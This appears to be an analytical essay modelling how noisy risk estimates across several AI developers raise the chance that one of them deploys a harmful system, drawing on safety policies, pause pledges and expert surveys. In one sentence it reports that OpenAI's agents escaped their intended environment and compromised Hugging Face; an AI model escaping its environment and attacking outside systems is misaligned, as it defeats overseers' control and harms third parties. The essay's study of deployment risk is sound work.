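At large gaps, the probability of crossing depends heavily on the shape of the error distribution. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is bell-shaped but has much heavier tails than a normal distribution. If it is scaled to the same σ, at least one of nine developers crosses a gap of 3 about 6% of the time, five times as often as with normal errors. At a gap of 2 the probabilities are nearly the same, 17% with the t distribution and 19% with the normal. At a gap of 1 the heavy tails lower the probability from 79% to 58%, because a distribution with more very large errors and the same σ must also have more very small ones. Assuming normal errors is therefore most dangerous for systems with large gaps, where a mistaken deployment seems least likely.

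Bostrom and colleagues also consider agents who lean towards pessimism. If errors are normally distributed, this pessimism widens the gap. If each of nine developers underrates a system by half a σ on average, a gap of 1σ works like a gap of 1.5σ, and the crossing probability falls from 79% to 46%. Such pessimism can offset the curse for a group of a certain size, but the probability still rises as the group grows. With 20 equally pessimistic developers, at least one would cross the line 75% of the time.

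### When another developer matters a lot, and when it hardly matters

The expected maximum grows slowly with N, but how much extra developers raise the probability that at least one estimate crosses the line depends on the size of the gap.

Let p = 1 − Φ(g) be the chance that one particular developer crosses. Summing p over all N developers gives N·p, which is also the average number that cross. This sum is higher than the probability that at least one crosses, because it counts a case twice if two developers cross in it. When p is small enough, such cases are rare, and the probability is close to N·p. At a gap of 2, p is 2.3%, so for nine developers the sum is 20.5%, and the exact probability is 18.7%.

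In this range, doubling the number of developers nearly doubles the chance that at least one estimate crosses the line. Going from 9 developers to 18 raises the expected largest error by only about a third of a σ, from 1.485 to 1.82, but it raises the crossing probability from 18.7% to 33.9% at a gap of 2, and from 1.2% to 2.4% at a gap of 3. At these gaps, only the upper tail of the largest error's distribution is above the line, and the tail is so steep that a small upward shift greatly increases the probability of crossing.

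Miscounting the developers therefore affects the crossing probability more than the average excess. If we count nine developers when there are twelve, we understate the average excess by only about 9%, but at a gap of 2 we calculate a crossing probability of 18.7% instead of the true 24.1%.

When N·p is well above 1, the crossing probability is close to 100%. At a gap of 1, going from 9 developers to 18 raises it from 79% to 96%, and developers beyond those 18 can add less than 5 points in total. The shift between the two patterns comes roughly where N·p equals 1, which happens when the gap equals L, the level used earlier to find the growth rate of the maximum. For nine developers, L is 1.22. Each extra developer raises the crossing probability by nearly p if the gap is well above L, but if the gap is well below L, at least one estimate would probably have crossed the line without the extra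 developer.

The two patterns also differ in how many developers cross the line. With nine developers and a gap of 2, only one developer crosses in 91% of the cases where any do, so persuading that developer to wait would prevent the deployment. With a gap of 1, at least two cross in more than half of such cases, so holding back the most optimistic developer would often just leave the decision to the next most optimistic.

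N is the number of independent estimates, not the number of developers, and each developer can make more than one. If the same nine developers assess five different systems, each with a gap of 2 and fresh errors, they make 45 independent estimates, and the probability of at least one wrong deployment is 64%. The same applies to a single system if developers keep reassessing it from scratch and deploy on the first favourable result. Reassessments that reuse the earlier evidence would add much less to that probability.

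Noise again has a stronger effect than the number of developers. Suppose a system is worth −20, the threshold is zero and nine developers judge it with a σ of 10. The gap is then 2 standard deviations, and the crossing probability is 18.7%. Doubling σ to 20 halves the gap to 1 and raises the probability to 79%. Reaching 79% by adding developers instead would take 59 more, for a total of 68. Halving σ from 10 to 5 widens the gap to 4 and cuts the probability to about 0.03%.

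### From values to risk probabilities

AI developers and their critics usually talk about risk as a probability, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe, rather than as net value on a numerical scale. Adding normal errors directly to a probability does not work well because it can produce impossible values. If the true risk were 20% and σ were 10 percentage points, about one estimate in 44 would be below zero.

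The usual remedy is to convert the probability to log-odds. A 20% risk means odds of 1 to 4, and the natural logarithm of 1/4 is −1.39. In general:

log-odds of p = ln(p/(1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero. The scale has no limit in either direction, so adding a normally distributed error can never produce a probability below 0% or above 100%. An error of +1 multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, and an error of −1 divides them by e.

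Satopää and colleagues model their forecasts this way, as log-odds plus a normally distributed error, after adjusting for how far each group of forecasters leans towards or away from 50%. They call normality a strong assumption that may not always be justified. They replaced forecasts of exactly 0% and 100%, whose log-odds are infinite, with 1% and 99%. On this scale, a developer's estimate of exactly zero risk would cross any threshold.

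Suppose that the true risk of a catastrophe from deploying a system is 20%, and that each developer deploys if it estimates the risk to be below 5%. The developers agree about the benefits, so only the risk estimate matters. The noise σ is 1 in log-odds, so about two-thirds of estimates fall between 8% and 40%. These numbers are invented, and a noise of 1 may well be too low. In a survey of 1,321 AI researchers reported in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A noise of 1 around the survey's median of 5% would give a range of only 1% to 21%.

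A crossing now happens when an estimate falls below the line, but because the bell curve is symmetrical, the formula stays the same. The calculation goes as follows:

- The true risk of 20% has log-odds of −1.386, and the 5% line has log-odds of −2.944.
- The gap is the difference between them divided by σ, or 1.56.
- One developer crosses with probability 1 − Φ(1.56), or 6%.
- At least one of nine developers crosses with probability 1 − 0.940⁹, or about 42%.

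On average, the lowest of the nine estimates is 1.485 below the true log-odds, at −2.87, which corresponds to a risk of 5.4%. The most optimistic developer therefore typically estimates the risk at little more than a quarter of its true value. Because 5.4% is just above the 5% line, the probability that at least one estimate falls below that line is a little under one half.

The result is sensitive to the true risk:

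| True risk | Gap | One developer crosses | At least one of nine crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 22.7% | 90% |
| 20% | 1.56 | 6.0% | 42% |
| 30% | 2.10 | 1.8% | 15% |
| 50% | 2.94 | 0.2% | 1.4% |

With these numbers, at least one of the nine developers would nearly always deploy a system with twice the risk they all consider acceptable, but would hardly ever deploy one with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe.

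More noise makes a crossing much more likely. For two of the forecasting questions, one about the ratification of a European bailout fund and one about the Japanese stock market, Satopää and colleagues estimate error variances of 2.43 and 1.77, which correspond to a σ of 1.56 and 1.33 in log-odds. In the example with nine developers and a true risk of 20%, these noise levels would raise the crossing probability from 42% to 79% and 69%, respectively.

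But they also found that all their groups of forecasters were underconfident: their forecasts were on average too close to 50%. Developers with the same habit would tend to overstate a 20% risk. If the log-odds of their estimates averaged only 0.8 times the true value, the gap in the example would widen to 1.84, and the crossing probability would fall to 26%.

### Does the result need a "true" probability?

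The example assumes that the true risk is 20% and that each developer's estimate differs from it by random noise. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) argues that this kind of model is implausible because it relies on the debatable idea of a true probability and implies that forecasters all apply the same method to the same data and make many small mistakes. According to the paper, forecasters disagree mostly because they have, or use, different information.

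This is a fair criticism of the example, but the crossing formula doesn't depend on the example's assumptions. It requires only that each developer wrongly goes ahead with probability p, independently of the others. Suppose 20% of systems are harmful and the rest are harmless, with no probabilities attached to any particular system. Each developer runs its own safety test, which passes 90% of harmless systems and 15% of harmful ones. Of the systems that pass one such test, 4% are harmful, so a developer that sees a pass correctly estimates the risk at 4% and deploys. No developer has made a reasoning error, and each developer's estimates are accurate on average.

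But when nine developers each test a harmful system, the probability that it passes at least one test is 1 − 0.85⁹, or 77%. A harmless system is practically certain to pass at least one. Among the systems that somebody deploys, 16% are harmful, which is four times what each deploying developer estimates and not much lower than the 20% that would be harmful without any testing.

This result depends heavily on how much information the developers share. Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed one. One coin is drawn, and two people each see it come up heads. Each correctly puts the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3, whether they watched the same flip or separate flips. But the best estimate from their combined information is 2/3 if they watched the same flip and 4/5 if they watched separate ones. If all nine developers relied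 on a single shared safety test, a harmful system would slip through only 15% of the time, and 4% of deployed systems would be harmful, the same as with one developer.

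## How many AI developers decide separately?

Most of the examples so far have used nine developers, which is also the number of companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July 2026: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of experts grade leading AI companies on safety. It chose the nine using a public ranking of AI models on April 11, 2026, and signs of continued investment in new systems. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

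Those criteria suit a comparison of safety practices, but they don't identify the companies that could build a particular system. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on the selection date, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment. Other organisations have used other criteria and reached different counts.

### From five to twenty

In July 2025 the European Union completed a voluntary code that helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with its AI Act. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code, wrote in an accompanying statement that they had assumed "only about 5-15 providers" would fall under its strictest obligations. They had in mind developers whose models match or exceed the most advanced ones, and they worried that the law as written would soon cover many more.

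By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had found 33 publicly disclosed models trained with an estimated 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) or more. The AI Act presumes that a model trained above this level poses systemic risk. Twelve developers trained the 33 models: Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai.

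A developer that crossed the line once stays on this list even if its rivals have since used far more compute. Inflection's two models each used about 10²⁵ FLOP, while xAI's Grok-3 used roughly 46 times as much. Only five of the twelve developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) had a model within a factor of ten of Grok-3, and Meta is included only because of a model that was still in training. The compute estimates are also rough. Those that Epoch AI infers from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and Epoch AI could not confidently place 22 other models below the line.

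METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists twelve developers, but only six of them had a model on Epoch AI's list. METR evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and its list covers developers that have published a policy for handling severe risks from their most advanced systems. The list dates from between September 2025 and February 2026, based on the versions of the policies it includes. The six developers without a model on Epoch AI's list are Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft and Naver. METR's list includes no Chinese companies.

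The lists from the Future of Life Institute, Epoch AI and METR include 20 developers in total. Only five are on all three lists, and they are the same five whose training runs were within a factor of ten of the largest. So five is a reasonable count for a system that only the largest developers could build, and 20 for one that needs substantial resources but not the latest capability. Even the count of 20 omits some strong developers, including Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models.

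### Counting models instead of developers

Forecasts of the number of AI models are much higher, but most of those models don't come from additional developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. Each new model does bring a new estimate, but an estimate that reuses the developer's earlier methods adds less to the risk than one made from scratch.

The forecasts still help show which way N is likely to move. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extends trends from May 2025 and projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives 90% ranges of 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028.

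The number of models hardly grows if the compute threshold for counting them rises with the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* has a median forecast of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date. Epoch AI expects 11 such models in 2030, though its scenarios range from 3 to 56. The low scenario assumes that only one or two developers keep up with the cost of the largest training runs.

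Which trend matters depends on which systems could do serious harm. If only the newest and largest could, N may stay roughly constant, or fall as training gets more expensive. But if any system with a certain capability could, such as the ability to help design a biological weapon, then N rises every year as that capability becomes cheaper to reach.

### The expected error and crossing probability for each count

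The table shows the expected maximum, in units of σ, and the crossing probability for each of these counts. Both are calculated from their formulas, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, σ.

| N | What the number represents | Expected maximum | Crossing probability, g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Developers on all three lists; low end of the EU experts' range | 1.16 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
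| 9 | Companies in the Future of Life Institute's index | 1.49 | 79% | 19% | 1.2% |
| 12 | Developers on Epoch AI's list, or on METR's | 1.63 | 87% | 24% | 1.6% |
| 15 | High end of the EU experts' range | 1.74 | 93% | 29% | 2.0% |
| 20 | Developers on at least one of the three lists | 1.87 | 97% | 37% | 2.7% |
| 50 | Hypothetical: a capability that has spread widely | 2.25 | >99.9% | 68% | 6.5% |

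For every developer count considered, a wrongful deployment is more likely than not if the system is one σ below the threshold, and unlikely if it is three σ below. The number of developers matters most in between. At two σ below, going from 5 developers to 20 more than triples the probability of a wrongful deployment, from 11% to 37%.

Noise 25% higher than we thought would raise the crossing probability slightly more than counting 20 developers instead of nine. With nine developers, the extra noise would shrink a gap of 2 to 1.6 and raise the probability from 19% to 40%.

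### What happens while a capability is withheld

N also depends on how long the leading developers wait. If the first few developers able to build a system all decide against deploying it, others will catch up, and each will then make its own decision.

N grows fastest if one of the developers that catch up releases an open-weight model, meaning it publishes the model's trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Everyone with a copy can then decide separately what to use the model for, and some will be able to remove its safeguards by training it further. The developer can't recall the model once it is published. For any harm that a downloaded copy could do, N jumps from the number of developers to the number of users capable of causing it, which could be far more than the 50 in the table's hypothetical row.

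Suppose five developers can build a system with a gap of 2, and all five decline to deploy it. Later, 20 developers can build it. If the first five stick to their estimates, there is a 29% chance that at least one of the 15 newcomers deploys it. If 50 developers can build it, the chance that at least one of the 45 newcomers deploys it is 64%.

However, waiting also gives everyone time to learn, which reduces the noise. With nine developers and a gap of 2, the crossing probability stays the same if the number of developers grows to 20 while σ falls by 14%, or to 50 while σ falls by 24%. A delay can therefore lower the risk even as more developers catch up if it produces good safety research, but without any learning it only adds decision-makers.

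A developer can also withhold a system from the public and still use it internally. According to Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the risk of losing control of an AI system may be about as high with internal use as with any other kind of deployment. The decision that matters most for this risk may come well before any public release.

### Is each developer really a separate decision?

The table assumes that each developer looks at its own estimate, compares it with the threshold and acts without regard to the others. Real developers watch each other closely. To see how much this matters, we can calculate an effective N: the number of fully separate developers that would produce the same crossing probability P at the same gap. Solving P = 1 − Φ(g)^N for N gives:

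effective N = ln(1 − P) / ln Φ(g)

Governments can lower the effective N by gaining the power to stop several developers at once. The Future of Life Institute reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it within days, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Five of the institute's nine companies are American. If the US government could block all five, and judged each system with its own independent error, as noisy as theirs and with the same threshold, the chance that someone deploys the system at a gap of 1 would fall from 79% to 54%. That is the chance with between four and five separate developers. The American companies would add very little to the risk, because a wrongful deployment by one of them would require mistakes by both the company and the government, while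 the other four companies would still decide alone.

### Developers that follow

A developer may deploy a system because another has already deployed something similar. Some published safety policies provide for this. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists the capabilities of other public models as one consideration in deciding whether a model's risk of misuse is acceptable. The framework notes that Google's own release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

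This reasoning can be sound, because once a dangerous capability is freely available, another source of it may do little further harm. But the follower's decision still depends on the leader's.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar clause with more conditions. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. How far OpenAI may lower its requirements therefore still depends on the choices of a less careful developer.

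Meta's framework has no such clause in its description of risk thresholds, and part of it discourages following other developers. Meta counts an outcome as a catastrophic risk only if nobody could cause it without general-purpose AI. A competitor's release doesn't weaken this test, because the comparison is with a world that lacks such AI. But one of the criteria for Meta's highest risk category is that a model could "uniquely enable" an attack, and a model might stop meeting this criterion once a competitor's model enables the same attack.

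Followers reduce the effective N only if they would never go first. If four of nine developers only ever follow, just the other five can start a deployment, and the crossing probability at a gap of 2 is 11% instead of 19%. If all nine are willing both to go first and to follow, the probability stays at 19%, but a single mistake leads to nine deployments. On average, 1.7 developers would then deploy the harmful system, compared with 0.2 if they all acted separately. This difference matters a great deal if the damage grows with each deployment, but not if the first one does all the damage.

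Some followers may also treat a release as evidence that the system is safe, which misleads them if they forget how many developers could have released it. Suppose a system is equally likely to be one σ above the threshold or one σ below it. If one particular developer, chosen in advance, decides to deploy, the chance that the system is above the threshold rises from 50% to 84%. But if we know only that at least one of nine developers decided to deploy, the chance rises only to 56%, because at least one of the nine would probably deploy even a system below the threshold. If we also know that the other eight evaluated the system and declined, the nine decisions together are strong evidence that deploying it was a mistake.

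### Pledges that depend on competitors

Several developers once promised to stop on their own if their systems became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped such pledges, and that some have made theirs depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic made the change most explicitly. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, explains that it did so because the overall risk depends on many developers, and if one of them paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's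 *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* recounts that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave *Time* magazine much the same reason, saying that unilateral commitments had not made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The policy now commits Anthropic to delay in two cases, both involving models capable of automating or dramatically speeding up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

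The first commitment covers a case where N is 1, and the second covers a case where all the other developers are already careful. Neither covers the case where several developers can build the system and some of them are careless or nobody knows how careful they are. The most optimistic estimate is most likely to determine the outcome in that case. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

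If one of nine developers kept a pledge to hold back a system whatever its own estimate, the crossing probability at a gap of 2 would fall only from 18.7% to 16.8%. This supports Anthropic's view that one developer can do little alone. If five of the nine did the same, the probability would fall to 8.8%. A single pledge therefore achieves much more if others follow it, which is part of the critics' case. One of the institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

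Anthropic's argument also drops the model's assumption that deployment has the same value whoever does it. If having a careful developer at the frontier makes everyone safer, for instance through its research, then its absence does harm that the crossing probability leaves out. That harm is hard to judge, and a developer that sees itself as the careful one has an interest in overestimating it. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

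Whether a conditional pledge lowers the effective N depends on what the developer does while it is unsure about its competitors. OpenAI's clause keeps the full safeguards in place until OpenAI confirms that a competitor has released a comparable system without them. Anthropic's commitments require it to delay only once it has good evidence about its competitors.

Suppose that six of nine developers would hold back a system with a gap of 2 unless someone else deployed it first. Only the other three could start a wrongful deployment, so the crossing probability would be 6.7%. If the six would instead hold back only once they had proof that all the others were doing so, all nine would decide separately until that proof arrived, and the probability would remain 18.7%.

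The leading developers' recent offers to pause are mostly of the second kind. In a June 2026 statement quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that Anthropic also wrote that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to agree. OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have also endorsed the option of a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that no company has committed to moving first, and that the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Until the developers agree to pause, these offers don't change N. If they did agree, N for the systems covered would fall to the number of developers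 outside the agreement.

### Developers that act out of fear

A developer can deploy a system without being optimistic about its risk. It may think the system is too dangerous but deploy it anyway, because it expects that a rival would otherwise deploy first and believes that coming second would be worse.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this argument for a whole country in September 2026. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same fear among American developers and policymakers. In a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other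 does, but both would be better off if both held back.

In the model, fear that a rival will go ahead anyway lowers a developer's threshold for deploying. A developer that would normally deploy only if its estimate were above zero might then accept an estimate of −5. If σ is 10, this narrows the gap by half a σ. With nine developers and an initial gap of 2σ, lowering every threshold by half a σ raises the probability that at least one developer crosses it from 19% to 46%. Reaching 46% with the original threshold would take 27 developers. If fear lowers every threshold by a whole σ, the equivalent number is 68.

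Fear therefore has a larger effect than any plausible miscount of developers. It can also reinforce itself. A developer that correctly believes a system is one σ below the threshold would calculate a 75% chance that at least one of eight rivals will deploy it anyway. If this persuades the developer to deploy first, and its rivals reason the same way, all nine may deploy a system that most of them believe is harmful. The size of the largest error then no longer matters, and better risk estimates would not help.

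But competition doesn't rule out every unilateral pause. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its development of new models after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause was only partial, though, and it followed an actual incident, which is much stronger evidence than a forecast.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that developers had to coordinate to slow the race. People who see the problem this way think the main obstacle is a lack of coordination, not disagreement about how large the risk is.

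### Organisations that never became developers

Every count in the table leaves out organisations that could have become AI developers but estimated the risk and judged it too high. The developers that remain may therefore be more optimistic on average than all the organisations that estimated the risk.

Suppose that 18 organisations had the money and talent to build advanced AI. Each judged the dangers with its own error, and only the nine most optimistic went ahead. If the organisations' errors haven't changed since then, the highest estimate among the nine developers is also the highest of the original 18, so the effective N is 18. Its expected excess is then 1.82σ, instead of 1.49σ for N = 9, and at a gap of 2 the crossing probability is 34% instead of 19%.

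If each developer's error in judging a new system is unrelated to the error it made when it entered, the selection has no effect and the effective N is nine. The two errors are probably partly correlated, because an organisation's general outlook on AI risk is likely to influence how it reads the evidence about a particular system. Even a moderate correlation preserves most of the selection effect. If the correlation is 0.5, and only organisations whose earlier estimate was above the median entered, nine entrants still have a crossing probability of about 32% at a gap of 2.

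Selection can continue inside a company as worried employees leave. Axios reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI to build systems that might be impossible to control. If people like him leave and less worried colleagues stay, a company's estimates could gradually become more optimistic without any new evidence.

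But people also decide whether to work at an AI developer for reasons other than how dangerous they think AI is. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, and he had not left. An organisation can likewise enter the field because it is worried and thinks it will be more careful than the others. If enough enter for that reason, developers may be no more optimistic than the organisations that stayed out, though they may still deploy AI out of fear of their rivals.

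## How widely do actual AI risk estimates differ?

The crossing probabilities depend heavily on σ, but we assumed that σ was 1 in log-odds in the worked example with a true risk of 20%. To check that figure directly, we would need several developers' numerical estimates of the risk from the same system, which developers don't seem to publish. The available evidence is less direct and consists of surveys of experts, remarks by company heads, and risk reports that grade dangers in words.

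### Surveys and panels

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is one of the most recent sources. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe it as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, its organisers asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts gave separate answers for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers:

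| Scenario for AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Difference in log-odds | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

To estimate σ, we need to know how widely the panel's answers varied, which the median doesn't show. A panel whose members all answered 10% could have the same median as one whose answers ranged from 0.1% to 90%. The experts' written reasons show that they disagreed. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, and others were less confident of that.

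The latest measure we have of how widely estimates differ is a 2023 survey of AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), respondents were asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Excluding the top and bottom 5% of answers, estimates ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean answer was 16.2% and the median was 5%. These answers are now three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

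### Turning a spread into σ

The usual way to measure the width of a set of answers is by its quartiles, the points that cut off the lowest and highest quarter. In a normal distribution the quartiles lie 0.674σ below and above the centre, so they are 1.35σ apart. To get σ from a survey, we convert both quartiles to log-odds and divide the difference by 1.35:

σ ≈ (log-odds of upper quartile − log-odds of lower quartile) / 1.35

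The same method works for any two percentiles if we change the divisor. For the 2023 survey we can use the median and the 95th percentile, which are 1.645σ apart. We can't use the 5th percentile because it is 0%, which has infinite log-odds.

- The median of 5% has log-odds of −2.94.
- The 95th percentile of 70% has log-odds of +0.85.
- The difference is 3.79, and dividing it by 1.645 gives a σ of 2.3.

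With a σ of 2.3, the quartiles would be about 1.1% and 20%.

This estimate uses only the upper half of the answers, so it needs checking against the mean and against a differently worded question. If log-odds are normally distributed around a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2% requires a σ of about 2.4. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, once AI outperforms humans at every task. The same distribution with a σ of 2.3 would put 37% of answers at 10% or more. The close match is partly luck, since the questions differ, but it suggests that the distribution isn't badly wrong in this part of the range.

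Suppose nine developers were drawn at random from the surveyed researchers. Their lowest estimate would on average be 1.485 × 2.3, or 3.4, below the middle in log-odds, which divides the odds by about 30. The lowest estimate would typically be 0.17%, or about 1 in 580, if the true risk were 5%, and 0.8% if it were 20%.

The actual answers were even more extreme at the low end. At least 5% of the researchers answered 0%, possibly after rounding. A random group of nine therefore has at least a 37% chance of including someone who answered 0% and would accept any system that brought some benefit.

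At a σ of 2.3, it would also no longer be true that very dangerous systems are unlikely to be deployed. With a limit of 5% and a true risk of 50%, the chance that at least one of nine developers deploys is 1.4% at a σ of 1 and 61% at a σ of 2.3.

Published lists of well-known people's estimates show a similar spread. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eight, from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at 10–20%, to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. If we use the middle of each range and treat figures such as ">80%" as exact, the quartiles are about 19% and 90%. Their log-odds are −1.45 and 2.20, so the formula gives a σ of 2.7. This isn't a random sample, since people are included in such lists partly because they hold striking views. The list's median is about 48%, nearly ten times the survey's.

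### What the spread contains besides error

Survey questions are much vaguer than the one a developer faces about a single system, so some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions.

The panel's medians show how large this effect could be. Under rapid progress, the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe is 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100, a difference of 2.4 in log-odds. If two people agreed with the panel but one was thinking of 2030 and the other of 2100, their answers would differ by one σ in the 2023 survey. The definition of harm matters even more. The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least one event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 5% chance of a catastrophe by the same year under rapid progress, a difference of 3.4 in log-odds.

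These are the largest differences that a change of date or definition might cause, but the 2023 respondents all read the same sentence. It had no deadline, though adding one seems to have made little difference. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years and 16.2% without a deadline, perhaps because most of the researchers were already thinking about this century. Each respondent still had to decide how bad "severe disempowerment" had to be.

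Developers may also disagree because their values differ. One that cares more about the benefits of AI might accept a risk that another rejects, but that difference in thresholds shouldn't count as noise. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of such disagreements in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises, then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent with each other.

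The guests mostly disagreed about forecasts and about cause and effect. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. At least one of them must be wrong, so their disagreement resembles the error in the model more than a clash of values would.

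But an error about AI in general isn't necessarily an error about one deployment. How soon AI will surpass humans greatly affects the chance of a catastrophe this century, but it hardly affects the danger of a system that already exists and is waiting for release. Judging by the panel's figures, someone certain of slow progress and someone certain of rapid progress would differ by 1.7 in log-odds about a catastrophe by 2100, even if both shared the median expert's view of each scenario.

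A general probability also combines the risk from many systems, including ones nobody has designed yet. Suppose a researcher's 5% came from 100 future systems with equal and independent risks of 0.05% each. Another researcher could have the same opinion of every system but expect 400 of them, and so answer 19%. The survey would record a large disagreement, although there would be none in the model.

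### The people who answer and the people who decide

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard University, using a question adapted from the 2023 survey of researchers. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% band, while the researchers' median was 5%. The paper attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and partly to changes in the wording, the answer format and AI itself in the two years or more between the surveys. The two medians differ by about 3 in log-odds, which is more than the σ among the researchers. The people who run AI companies may also differ from the surveyed researchers.

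If AI developers are a selected group, they may disagree less among themselves than researchers do. If only people with estimates below the survey's median became AI developers, the standard deviation of their log-odds would be about 1.4, or 60% of the full group's 2.3. But their average estimate would also be lower, which would do more harm than the narrower spread would prevent.

An organisation's estimate can also be less noisy than one person's if it pools the views of many employees, because some of their individual errors cancel. Pooling helps less if the employees all read the same internal documents, or if the chief executive decides alone.

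Few heads of AI companies give numerical risk estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from November 2025, collects statements by three company heads but gives a probability only from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole at 10–25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Elon Musk of xAI has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation's existence.

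A single numerical answer can't show how widely estimates differ, and Amodei's range describes only his own uncertainty. His figure also covers anything that might go wrong with AI, including at other companies, so it isn't the risk he would assign to Anthropic's next model.

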